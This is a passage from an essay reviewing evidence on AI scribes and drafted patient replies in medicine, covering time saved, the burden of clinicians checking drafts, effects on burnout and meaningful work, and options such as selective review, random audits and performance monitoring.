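| UCLA trial, Nabla group | 4 min 30 s to 3 min 49 s | 4 min 22 s to 4 min 4 s | 23 seconds |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (medians) | 7.5 to 7.0 min | 9.2 to 9.0 min | About 18 seconds |
| Study of 3,442 physicians | 5.3 to 4.8 min | 5.0 to 4.7 min | About 12 seconds |

Clinicians without a scribe also got faster in all three studies. In a simple before-and-after comparison, Nabla would have appeared to save 41 seconds instead of 23. The many scribe studies with no comparison group may overstate time savings for the same reason.

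These averages may understate how much time a scribe can save someone who uses it all the time. The physicians in the UCLA trial used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all the savings came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each.

Clinicians in Wisconsin used their scribe more and saved more time. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial in which 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in three waves. The researchers chose the order at random, and clinicians who were still waiting served as the comparison group. The median clinician used the scribe for 71% of notes. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

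In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But clinicians then had to review and edit the scribe's note, and the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter. This may help explain why typing less doesn't shorten the day as much as one might expect.

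### The largest study, and work after hours

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, tracked 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 got access to a scribe. The researchers compared how their time changed with how it changed among colleagues who had no scribe. These were the differences for every eight hours of scheduled appointments:

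| Measure | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| All time in the record system | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Time in the record system outside scheduled hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |

For a doctor with 16 half-hour appointments, 16 minutes is one minute per patient. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved about 27 minutes on notes, but only 32% of those with access used it that much. The study was not randomised, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so keen users may have inflated the averages.

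Clinicians' total time in the record system fell by less than their time on notes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved minutes on other tasks, such as checking documentation for accuracy, answering messages or following up test results. HealthManagement (2026), a trade journal, argues that the unchanged after-hours work is consistent with checking having taken up much of the saved time. But the study didn't measure how clinicians reallocated their time, and they may instead have answered more messages in the evening. HealthManagement acknowledges that nobody has yet published a direct measurement of the time clinicians spend checking.

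The Wisconsin trial's effect on after-hours work is also uncertain. After the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, this work fell by 0.19 hours a day, about 11 minutes, but the confidence interval reached zero. Yet ten of the clinicians said in interviews that they rarely worked after hours once they had the scribe.

Clinicians may well overestimate how much time they save. HealthManagement cites a 2026 study in which they perceived larger reductions in documentation time than objective measurements supported. This is a problem for research that relies on their estimates. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) had editing data on a very large number of European notes but relied on a survey of 177 clinicians for changes in documentation time.

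### Burnout falls more clearly than time

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment caused by work. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with the control group, although only Nabla saved a significant amount of time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment also rose, but not significantly. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, lists a third randomised trial in which burnout and note time both fell.

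Studies without a control group report large improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Gong and colleagues combined this result with two similar ones and estimated that scribes would reduce the number of burned-out clinicians by about 180 per 1,000. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, because it comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons and studies with disappointing results may not have been published. Their estimate for a new hospital ranges from a very large decrease in burnout to a substantial increase.

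Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-site study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Clinicians in Wisconsin said they could focus more on the patient and felt less mental strain. Listening is surely less tiring than listening while typing, even if the note takes just as long to finish.

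A less favorable explanation is that everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe. People given a tool they wanted may answer a questionnaire about their work more positively, which would affect burnout scores much more than time logs. The trials can't separate the two explanations, though the improvement in Wisconsin seems rather large for this effect alone.

### Replies to patients

Drafted replies to patients can save less time. A doctor may need 30 seconds to type "Your results are normal, no need to come in", and could take as long to read a polite three-paragraph draft of the same answer.

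*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. With AI drafts, the physicians spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent significantly longer replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a non-English-language hospital, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept much of the draft, but they took longer to read before acting, and their total time in the inbox was about the same.

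A draft can't save time when the message needs no answer. HealthManagement cites a pilot in which the software drafted replies to about 80% of the messages that clinicians ended up not answering. Clinicians would have spent no time writing replies to those messages, so any time spent reading the drafts is lost.

Even so, many clinicians like the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In a five-week pilot that Gong and colleagues include, 162 physicians' average task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3, though adoption was only 20%. The physicians in San Diego valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. Editing a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes as long.

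A hospital could reasonably pay for AI drafting to make its staff happier, but if it wants to shorten their working hours, it should check the logs before relying on the survey.

### Why better models do not remove the cost of checking

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to make checking as easy as possible. It gathers a patient's medicines, home readings and conversations into a draft report on how well the patient is following their treatment. The physician reads the draft on a single page, with charts beside the sentences they support, and can edit any sentence there.

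Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports, 14 of them on urgent cases. They rated the drafts on 12 qualities using a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as their own manual work. The average was 4.86. They changed only about 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. But their average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, which is not significantly different from no saving. A report normally took them at least 15 minutes to write. If their ratings are right, reading and comparing must have taken nearly as long as writing, since they corrected so little.

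Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians remained responsible for each report, so they checked all of it, however good the draft was. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because there was no comparison group of physicians who were told they would not be held responsible. The physicians also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it, and one of the three was noticeably less impressed than the others. The software used a small language model. A stronger one might have received higher ratings for quality, but if the explanation is right, it would not have saved much more time.

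The formula shows why. A better model lowers p, the share of drafts that need correcting, but it doesn't by itself lower R. These are the savings per note with the invented figures from earlier:

| Share of drafts that need correcting | Two-minute check | Six-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 minutes saved | 1.2 minutes lost |
| 10% | 3.7 minutes saved | 0.3 minutes lost |
| None | 4 minutes saved | No change |

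Even a perfect model can save at most the time it takes to write a document minus the time it takes to read the draft (W − R), because the clinician doesn't know in advance which drafts are correct and has to read them all. The most it can save is large for a long document that is quick to check, and very small for a short message.

Each error also takes longer to find as the model improves. If one note in 100 contains a serious error and each check takes two minutes, a doctor who catches every error spends an average of 200 minutes checking notes for each error found. At one serious error in 1,000 notes, that rises to 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours. A doctor who catches only a third of the errors spends three times as long for each one caught.

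Clinicians can save more time by checking less, and many probably do. The primary care physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in patient messages were, at least formally, just as accountable as the three clinicians in Zhang's study. Some of the time that AI scribes save in ordinary clinics may therefore come from checks that were too quick, but we can't determine how much from the time studies.

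*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically how workers can accept AI output unchecked without being lazy or biased. In its model, a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. More thorough checks take more effort, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. A tiny difference in how good two workers are at spotting errors can lead one to check the AI's output and the other to accept it unchecked. Each choice is sensible for the worker who makes it, but the employer may be worse off than before it had AI, because it bears losses from failures that the worker doesn't.

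Better tools can lower R without making the review less careful, for example by linking each sentence of a note to the transcript. Zhang and colleagues suggest software that directs the clinician to the parts where its confidence is lowest. This would save more time, but only if the software identifies its own errors reliably and the clinician can safely leave the rest unread. A cautious doctor will still read the whole document as long as the signature covers all of it.

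A clinic can also have someone else do the checking. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafts the note and a remote human scribe reviews and finalises it. This reduces the clinician's share of the work, but the clinic has to pay the scribe. The scribe can check the draft against what people said, but not against what the doctor felt when examining the patient's abdomen.

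### Who gets the time

Patients probably benefit most during the visit itself. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed 20 patients, who described clinicians as more present and attentive. Patients can get this attention even if the clinician's workday is no shorter.

Some of the saved time goes into seeing more patients. In the five-site study, clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more visits a week than they would otherwise have had. Visits fell in both groups, but by less among those with a scribe. A clinician with 28 half-hour visits a week, or 14 hours of appointments, would save about 28 minutes a week on notes, and half an extra visit takes about 15 minutes. On this rough estimate, extra visits used up about half the time saved on notes, although none of the five organisations required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

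For a patient who can't get an appointment for two months, an extra half a visit per clinician per week is a good use of the saved time. A clinician who hoped to finish work earlier may disagree, and the study found no significant change in after-hours work on average. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, however, spent about 20 minutes less in the record system outside scheduled hours for every eight hours of appointments, and also had nearly two more visits a week.

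Hospitals gain some money too. In the five-site study, extra visits and changes in billing brought in about $167 a month per clinician, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. UCSF reports higher productivity and revenue among physicians with scribes at a single health system, but it is unclear whether they provided more care or just coded the same care differently. The Wisconsin system saved more by replacing remote human scribes. The number of its clinicians who used one fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

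A hospital can easily book more appointments than its doctors have time for if it ignores the time spent checking drafts. In the invented example, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day saves 56 minutes if each check takes two minutes. A manager who counts only the writing would think the scribe had freed 120 minutes, and might add four half-hour appointments. The doctor would then have to find another 64 minutes to check and correct the drafts, plus time for the four extra notes. The easiest way to find that time would be to check less carefully, because nobody times the checking.

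## Whether checking makes clinical work less meaningful

A clinician who works with AI spends less of the day writing and more of it checking. This probably makes the work more meaningful when the software takes over typing, but less meaningful when it takes over thinking, such as searching a scan or working out a diagnosis. There is little direct evidence, because studies have mostly measured burnout or satisfaction, or asked clinicians about tools they had never used.

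### What makes work meaningful

Meaningful work is worth doing for reasons beyond pay. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm borrow the philosopher Susan Wolf's idea that meaning has a subjective part and an objective part. A doctor who loves the job but prescribes useless treatments has only the subjective part, while one who saves lives but has stopped caring has only the objective part. A questionnaire can measure how clinicians feel about their work, but not whether the work is worthwhile.

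The psychologists Hackman and Oldham (1976) proposed in *Motivation through the Design of Work* that five characteristics of a job motivate the person who does it. Work feels meaningful when it uses a variety of skills, involves doing a whole task from beginning to end with a visible result ("task identity"), and affects other people. A worker who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes is more likely to find the job meaningful than one who fills boxes with paper clips, even if both jobs take about the same skill. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and they learn from feedback how well they are doing.

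Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, add relationships and recognition. Relationships matter partly because work is, for many people, the easiest place to form them, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* points out. Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, combine earlier lists into five features. The three lists overlap a good deal:

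| Feature | Hackman and Oldham | Smids and colleagues | Bankins and Formosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Task significance | Pursuing a purpose | Task significance |
| Use of skill | Skill variety | Exercising skills and self-development | Skill cultivation and use |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Seeing a task through | Task identity | – | Task integrity |
| Relationships | – | Social relationships | Belongingness |
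| Other | Feedback | Self-esteem and recognition | – |

Feedback appears in only one list, but it may be what a reviewer lacks most. Hackman and Oldham calculate a job's motivating potential like this:

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

In an invented example, a doctor's job scores 4 out of 7 for feedback and 6 for everything else, so its motivating potential is 6 × 6 × 4, or 144. If feedback alone falls to 2, the total halves to 72. Clinicians who check AI drafts usually never hear about the errors they miss, so even those who catch every error can't know that they have.

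Hackman and Oldham tested their model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven American businesses, and the results mostly supported it. The exception was task identity, which added very little to predictions of how meaningful people found their work. A doctor who no longer writes every note from start to finish may therefore lose less meaning than the model implies, though office and factory workers in the 1970s are an imperfect guide to doctors. The model also predicts that people with a strong need for personal growth will respond more to a complex job, so two nurses could feel differently about the same software.

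### Replacing, tending and amplifying

Bankins and Formosa describe three ways in which AI can change a job. It can take over some tasks while the worker does others. It can amplify the worker's skill, as with Corti, software that analyses emergency calls and recommends actions to the operator, who still handles the call. It can also create new work looking after the software, which Bankins and Formosa call "tending the machine".

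People can tend a machine by managing it or by minding it. Managing means training colleagues to use it, explaining its output and making sure it stays fair and accurate, which is varied work that takes judgement. Minding means doing small, repetitive jobs, such as labelling data or checking that the machine has recognised an image correctly. Bankins and Formosa expect managing to improve most of the five features and minding to damage them.

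Their examples of minding include checking AI output, so taken literally, the term covers clinician review. But they had in mind badly paid workers, often hired from outside, who see one fragment of a task and may have little idea what it is for. A GP who corrects an AI scribe's note, by contrast, knows the patient, can change the treatment plan, and will probably see the result at the next appointment.

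How review fits this scheme depends on what the software leaves the clinician to do. An AI scribe replaces the typing and adds a little minding, but the doctor still conducts the consultation. Image-reading software amplifies a radiologist who still reads the whole scan, but a radiologist who only confirms or dismisses its marks is minding it. A hospital can move radiologists from the first role to the second with the same software, just by allowing less time per scan.

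Some clinicians will get to manage the machine, for example by auditing a scribe's errors across thousands of notes or deciding which wards should use a sepsis score. There are far fewer of these jobs than drafts to check, and the jobs will probably go to senior staff. Bankins and Formosa warn that the benefits of AI at work tend to go to people already well placed, and that this can weaken solidarity between colleagues.

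Even managing an automated system can make work less meaningful. Bankins and Formosa cite a study of metro drivers whose employer moved them to supervisory work when driverless trains arrived. The drivers had broader duties than before, but found the work less significant overall because they no longer felt directly responsible for passengers' safety. Clinicians who review AI output, by contrast, are still responsible for each patient under the law and their licence. That responsibility is a burden, but it may also help to keep the work meaningful, as long as clinicians have enough control over the result to be fairly held responsible for it.

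### The case that review makes the work worse

Clinicians get some of the meaning of their work from making the judgement themselves. *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an INSEAD Knowledge article about a study of AI imaging tools in Danish hospitals, calls this authorship. It reports that software offering its own interpretation unsettles clinicians' sense of who they are. Clinicians often responded by making their own assessment before looking at the AI's, which let them feel they were still in charge. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this was.

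A clinician who reviews AI output is more like an editor than an author. *The impacts of generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) describes a similar shift in creative jobs, from creation to curation, and lists deskilling, loss of autonomy and isolation among the dangers. Many editors love their work, but they usually have a writer to talk to. A consultant who corrects a trainee's note is also teaching, but a doctor who corrects the same mistake in an AI scribe's notes every morning is not, unless the developer uses the corrections.

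Clinicians may also lose some of the thinking that goes into writing. One GP quoted by Bogdanffy and colleagues said that writing something down "reinforces what you thought" because it makes you consider what it means. If an AI scribe drafts the assessment, the doctor can agree with a sensible diagnosis without having worked one out. This is a loss even when the diagnosis is right, because working it out is one of the more interesting parts of the job. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the note, where typing that a patient's lungs were clear, for example, takes little thought.

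Another GP expected doctors to end up as the AI's assistants, "just saying, yes, no, yes, no". Both remarks come from one design workshop with 16 Australian GPs, so although they describe the worry well, they are poor evidence of how many doctors share it.

Danaher and Nyholm explain more precisely what someone in this position would lose. They argue that achievement is an important part of meaningful work, and that the size of an achievement depends on four things:

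1. How valuable the result is.
2. How far the person brought it about, by more than luck.
3. What it cost them in effort, time or training.
4. Whether they did it voluntarily.

Automation tends to weaken all of these except the last. Suppose a radiologist draws on years of training and searches a scan carefully, finding a faint brain bleed that most colleagues would have missed. The patient gets treatment in time. If software marks the bleed and the radiologist agrees, the patient is just as well off. But the radiologist has contributed less and spent less effort, and confirming a mark is a less valuable task than finding the bleed. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an achievement gap. They compare workers who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform in it.

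The achievement gap is the reverse of a better-known problem, the responsibility gap, in which software does harm and it is unclear whom to blame. In medicine the law largely closes the responsibility gap by blaming the clinician who signed, which sometimes makes them a liability sink. The achievement gap remains open because people can fairly credit the software for a correct draft, but ask why the doctor didn't notice the mistake in a wrong one. Clinicians probably find this unsatisfying.

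Catching a serious error is an achievement, since it takes skill and may save a life. But reviewers have fewer serious errors to catch as the software improves. If one note in 1,000 contains a serious error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day and never misses an error will find one every 50 working days on average. Colleagues and patients may never know that the doctor caught it, because the corrected note looks like any other.

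The strength of this argument depends on what we think a doctor's achievement is. AI takes much of it away if the achievement is writing the note or reading the scan, but may take away very little if it is the patient's recovery, for which doctors already share the credit with nurses, laboratories and drug companies. Easier methods have replaced doctors' skills before, and presumably few doctors want to go back to diagnosing diabetes by tasting urine. Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to the same result can itself be an achievement. They also suggest that people might take pride in what a whole team produces, but warn that this pride will feel empty unless each person's task feels essential to the result. Reviewing AI drafts is essential in this sense if the reviewer has enough time and information to find mistakes, but a reviewer who gets ten seconds per draft is there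 mainly to sign it and probably knows that.

### The case that review makes the work better

Bankins and Formosa expect AI to do little harm to the meaning of a job, and often some good, when it takes over simple, boring tasks, provided that the worker gets something comparable or more interesting to do instead. For most clinicians, the most obvious replacement is time with patients. Few people become nurses because they enjoy documentation. Checking a note is also dull, but it takes a doctor less time than typing one, so the change is unlikely to make the work less meaningful.

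The cardiologist Eric Topol made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Medicine* (2019). Topol hoped that AI would take over enough routine work to give doctors back the time to listen to, examine and get to know their patients. On this view, reviewing drafts is a minor burden in exchange for a job closer to what doctors wanted when they trained.

Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley replied in *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020) that the technology doesn't determine who benefits from the time it saves. Hospitals under financial pressure have good reason to use that time to see more patients, and their doctors may have little say. Sparrow and Hatherley therefore doubted that AI would make care more humane without changes to how health systems are run and paid for.

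In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 15 patients in eight hours, spending 24 minutes with each and eight minutes on each note. An AI scribe cuts the time per note to six minutes, including checking, which frees half an hour a day.

| | Patients | Minutes with each patient | Total minutes with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scribe | 15 | 24 | 360 |
| Doctor keeps the time | 15 | 26 | 390 |
| Hospital claims the time | 16 | 24 | 384 |

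Total time with patients rises by almost as much if the hospital uses the saved time for another patient as if the doctor keeps it. So even in the outcome that Sparrow and Hatherley fear, the doctor spends half an hour seeing another patient instead of doing paperwork, which is arguably more meaningful work. But no patient gets a longer conversation, and the doctor has one more person's troubles to deal with and less easy work to recover in. The two outcomes are very different for a doctor who values in-depth conversations, though the extra patient may be the better use of the time for one who worries about the waiting list.

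Clinicians seem to expect both more time with each patient and more patients. An Australian GP quoted by Bogdanffy and colleagues looked forward to less typing because "you can either spend more time with the patient or see more patients". In the five-site study of scribes, clinicians used roughly half the time they saved on notes for extra visits, though no employer required this. This is a milder result than Sparrow and Hatherley's argument implies, although employers may ask for more once they are used to the software.

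Review can be a chore, but it can also call for more skill. Danish GPs interviewed for *The Perceptions of Potential Prerequisites for Artificial Intelligence in Danish General Practice* (Jørgensen, Merrild and colleagues, 2025) suggested using AI as a sparring partner that would challenge their judgement and make them reflect. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis alone and then has to defend it against a good alternative uses more skill than one who only makes the diagnosis. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer is least likely to benefit, because they have no earlier opinion for it to challenge.

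### What studies of clinicians have found

*AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) is the most detailed study of how AI might change clinical jobs. A work psychologist watched 30 morning shifts in six intensive care units and interviewed 12 senior doctors and nurses. The paper reports a total of about 559 staff, though this may include some people more than once, since it averages nearly 19 per shift. The researchers assessed the jobs as they were, without AI, and then predicted what would change if software took over some of the work.

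The scenario gave AI the most control over monitoring patients' data, less over analysing data and writing documentation, even less over diagnosis and prescribing, and no direct contact with patients. These levels came from an earlier study that asked clinicians and data scientists what would work best, so the forecast assumes that hospitals will automate roughly what clinicians want automated.

On those assumptions, nurses gain more than doctors. Intensive care nurses often have to wait for a doctor's approval, and one senior nurse described standing at the bedside knowing that a patient needed a drug but not being allowed to give it. With AI to analyse the data, nurses might take on some of these decisions, though only after large changes in their training and legal responsibilities. Doctors would keep most of their autonomy. But both groups could lose much of their task identity and variety,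 because the software would do so much of the monitoring, analysis and documentation. Bienefeld and colleagues note that the effect on satisfaction depends on which tasks people consider part of who they are. Doctors, for example, may be glad to stop documenting but resent losing the analysis.

The researchers also expect doctors to have as many chances to solve problems as before, because confirming or refuting an AI's suggestion takes expert knowledge. This is the least convincing part of the forecast, since a task can require expertise without giving anyone much chance to use it, as when a doctor agrees with 98 suggestions out of 100. One head physician in the study said that the "detective work" of diagnosis is what makes the job so rewarding. Reading and agreeing with an AI's diagnosis is a different experience from working it out, even for a doctor who could have done so.

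Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed 12 GPs in northern Denmark, nine in 2019 and three in 2021, about made-up cases in which AI handled routine work or supported decisions. They chose GPs with an interest in new technology. No AI tool was in use in Danish general practice, so the GPs were guessing too.

One of the study's main findings is that AI must be "meaningful" in a GP's work, by which the researchers mean relevant and useful in practice, without pointless pop-ups, for instance. It would be a stretch to cite the study as evidence about meaningful work, but some of the GPs' comments are relevant. One hoped for "less useless work and more useful work", but expected the total amount of work to stay the same because the clinic would take on more patients and tasks. Several wanted to make the final decision themselves, and the question came up in the interviews of what AI is for if a GP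 must always approve its output, since double-checking takes time. The GPs also said they liked a demanding workload and would rather do a task well themselves than accept a poor result from software.

Jørgensen and colleagues found that GPs most resisted having AI in the consultation itself. They feared that it would come between them and their patients, and one worried about losing the sense of being the doctor who knows what has to be done. AI scribes have since been introduced into consultations, and clinicians and patients in the Wisconsin trial mostly liked them. The GPs may have imagined having to attend to a screen, whereas a scribe lets the doctor look away from one. Clinicians' predictions about AI are therefore worth hearing, but their views may change soon after they start using the tool.

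The same caution applies to Bogdanffy and colleagues, who combined 13 studies of 238 clinicians in primary care and stopped searching for new ones in February 2024, before scribes were common. They rate how well the studies support each finding. They have high confidence that clinicians see AI as an assistant that could relieve them of some tasks, and moderate confidence that some fear AI will replace them or shrink their role. They have low confidence that clinicians think AI may harm relationships with patients through a lack of human connection. These ratings concern whether clinicians hold such views, not whether the views are correct.

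Radiologists have used AI for longer than most doctors, and the largest survey of them is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, 2024). Of those who regularly used AI, 40.9% had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, regular users had 1.2 times the odds of burnout, which would raise a rate of 38.6% to about 43%. The link was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads and those less willing to accept AI.

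The survey can't show that AI caused the burnout, because participants answered it only once. Overworked departments may be more likely to buy the software. But the result is consistent with burnout depending on whether the software replaces a task or adds one. Scribes take over typing, and burnout mostly fell in trials of them, whereas image-reading software often gives radiologists marks to check in addition to the scan.

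Burnout and satisfaction are both distinct from meaning. An intensive care nurse can be exhausted by work that matters a great deal, while a doctor who spends the afternoon approving drafts may go home rested but bored. In Hackman and Oldham's data, the typical correlation between finding work meaningful and being satisfied with the job was 0.64, so each accounted for only about 41% of the variance in the other. Satisfaction is therefore a fair but very incomplete guide to meaning. The Wisconsin trial came closer by measuring professional fulfilment, which rose, but not significantly. Researchers could easily learn much more by adding a few questions about purpose, skill and autonomy to the next scribe trial.

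### A note, a reply and a scan

Until someone does that, the five features are mainly useful for working out which tools are likely to help and which to harm. The judgements in this table are inferences from the theories and studies above, not measurements.

| Feature | Scribe's note | Drafted reply to a patient | Flagged scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unchanged, since the patient is in the room | Weaker if messages become a queue to clear | Stronger if the radiologist finds more disease with the software's help |
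| Use of skill | Less typing and more listening, but less thinking if the software drafts the assessment | Less practice in explaining illness in plain words | Kept if the radiologist searches the whole scan |
| Autonomy | High, because changing a draft is easy | Fairly high, though the draft sets the tone and length | Lower, because dismissing a flag carries a legal risk |
| Seeing a task through | Little loss, if the task is the visit | Some loss, because the doctor finishes what software began | Lost if the radiologist only judges the marks |
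| Relationships | Better, with more attention to the patient | Uncertain | Worse if the software replaces a human second reader |

The scribe does the least to make clinical work less meaningful, because most of what it takes over is clerical. The assessment and plan is the part of the note worth protecting, since it is where the doctor decides what is wrong and what to do. A doctor could let the scribe draft the history and write those few lines personally. This would take perhaps a minute and keep the thinking with the doctor. It would also keep the scribe out of the section where Asgari and colleagues found the most major hallucinations.

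Whether drafted replies make the work less meaningful depends largely on the message. Nobody loses anything of value when software drafts "your prescription is ready", but when a frightened patient writes while waiting for a biopsy result, choosing the words of the reply is part of looking after the patient. People in the Duke University study felt more cared for by AI's replies than by physicians' own, so a doctor who insists on writing every reply may keep the more meaningful job but give some patients a slightly worse message. The study doesn't show that doctors should stop writing to patients, because the messages were hypothetical and no doctor in it knew the patient. Still, the conflict is real, and a doctor who cares more about purpose than authorship might sensibly start from the draft, though they may find it a little harder to enjoy a patient's thanks for the kind words.

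The same software can make a radiologist's job better or worse, depending on when the radiologist sees its marks. Radiologists who read the scan first still do the work of searching for abnormalities, but if they start from the marks, they share the credit with the software. Experiments are inconclusive on whether reading first makes the final diagnosis more accurate, but if it keeps the job worth doing, that is a separate reason to do it.

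INSEAD Knowledge describes a radiology department that introduced AI as a second reader and encouraged clinicians to record where they disagreed with it and discuss the patterns together. This gives radiologists some of the feedback that reviewers usually lack, and a reason to talk with colleagues. If the department also follows up the disputed cases, radiologists can learn when they were right to overrule the software. This takes time, and a department that bought the software to get through more scans may be reluctant to set that time aside.

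## Alternatives to reviewing every output

Clinicians could review only some AI outputs, or none, while hospitals and regulators look for errors in other ways. Reviewing fewer outputs saves a lot of time and can be safer than hurriedly checking all of them, but some patients will get a wrong output that no clinician has seen. The best-known trial of this idea is in Utah, but physicians there were still checking every prescription in August 2026, so the published results don't show how the AI performs without them.

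### The case for a smaller role

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that making the physician bear final responsibility for AI fits modern medicine badly. The FDA can assess a product and a hospital can test it on its own patients, but both still leave a great deal of the checking to the clinician in the room. Many clinicians have neither the time for this nor training in how AI fails, and they tend to defer to a machine that is usually right.

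Clinicians also can't see some failures while treating a patient. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), a summary of the article, gives Price's example of software that found pneumonia on X-rays. It worked at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings as well as signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would probably not have been able to tell.

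Often no suitable clinician is available to check the output. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price imagines a tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's job. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer, the tool is of little use to a town without an ophthalmologist.

For now, Price wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their part is, because a clinician who is simply "in the loop" may not know whether their job is to check a result's accuracy or explain it kindly to the patient. Hospitals should also train clinicians for the job and measure how well the clinician and the software do together. Price's more radical, longer-term proposal is for developers to test AI with minimal help from clinicians, so that it can work where expertise is scarce, and for experts to spot-check it after it goes on sale.

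The longer-term proposal would probably raise the standard of evidence, because developers could no longer assume that a doctor will catch the software's errors. Its weak point is local testing, which Price accepts that many small hospitals can't afford to staff. These hospitals often also have the fewest specialists to review outputs instead. They would depend on standards and test results from elsewhere, and the pneumonia software shows that results from one hospital can be a poor guide to performance at another.

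### Reviewing only the risky cases

A hospital can have clinicians review only the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do harm. A doctor might see every message that mentions chest pain, every dose above a set limit and anything the software marks as uncertain, while the rest go out unread. If an unread output is wrong, the hospital finds out only when a patient or pharmacist complains, or when someone gets ill.

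Whether reviewing only some outputs is safer than reviewing all of them depends on how well the hospital picks the cases. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Clinicians catch 40% of the errors when they read all 1,000. When they read only 100, they catch 80% of the errors in those 100, because they have more time and expect to find mistakes.

| | Read everything | Read 100, chosen well | Read 100, chosen badly |
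|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the outputs read | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Errors that reach patients | 18 | 14 | 26 |

Selecting the right outputs for review cuts clinicians' reading to a tenth and makes patients slightly safer, but poor selection lets through more errors than reading everything would. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so selection based on their confidence will be poor. A rule based on how much harm an error could do is more dependable, because anyone can tell in advance that a mistake with a blood thinner is worse than one with a hay fever tablet.

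### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, clinicians check a fixed share of outputs, usually after the patient has received them. Random selection can catch errors the AI made with high confidence that selective review misses, and it gives a fair estimate of the error rate. It does very little for the individual patient, because auditing 10% of outputs leaves about 90% of errors unseen.

An audit is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose a service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, makes a serious error in ten of them and audits 100. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, so the service will probably notice within a month or two. If it makes only one serious error a month, the chance is 10%, and it would take ten months on average for the sample to include one. The auditor also has to recognise the error, so it would be better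 for them to decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. Because audits come late, they are better suited to 90-day renewals, which a physician can still stop, than to emergency brain scans.

### Monitoring the whole system

In system monitoring, analysts track statistics on the tool's performance instead of reading individual outputs. For example, they might compare the share of patients a sepsis score flags each month with the share who turn out to have sepsis. They can do this separately for men and women or for each ward. A failure appears as a change or gap in those figures. If an update doubles false alarms, the hospital should see it within weeks.

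Monitoring is a better substitute for reviewing scans and risk scores than for reviewing text, because it requires a correct answer to compare the output with. A biopsy eventually shows whether a suspicious spot on a scan was cancer, but no later test shows whether a note left out something the patient said, and many clinics delete the recording of the visit.

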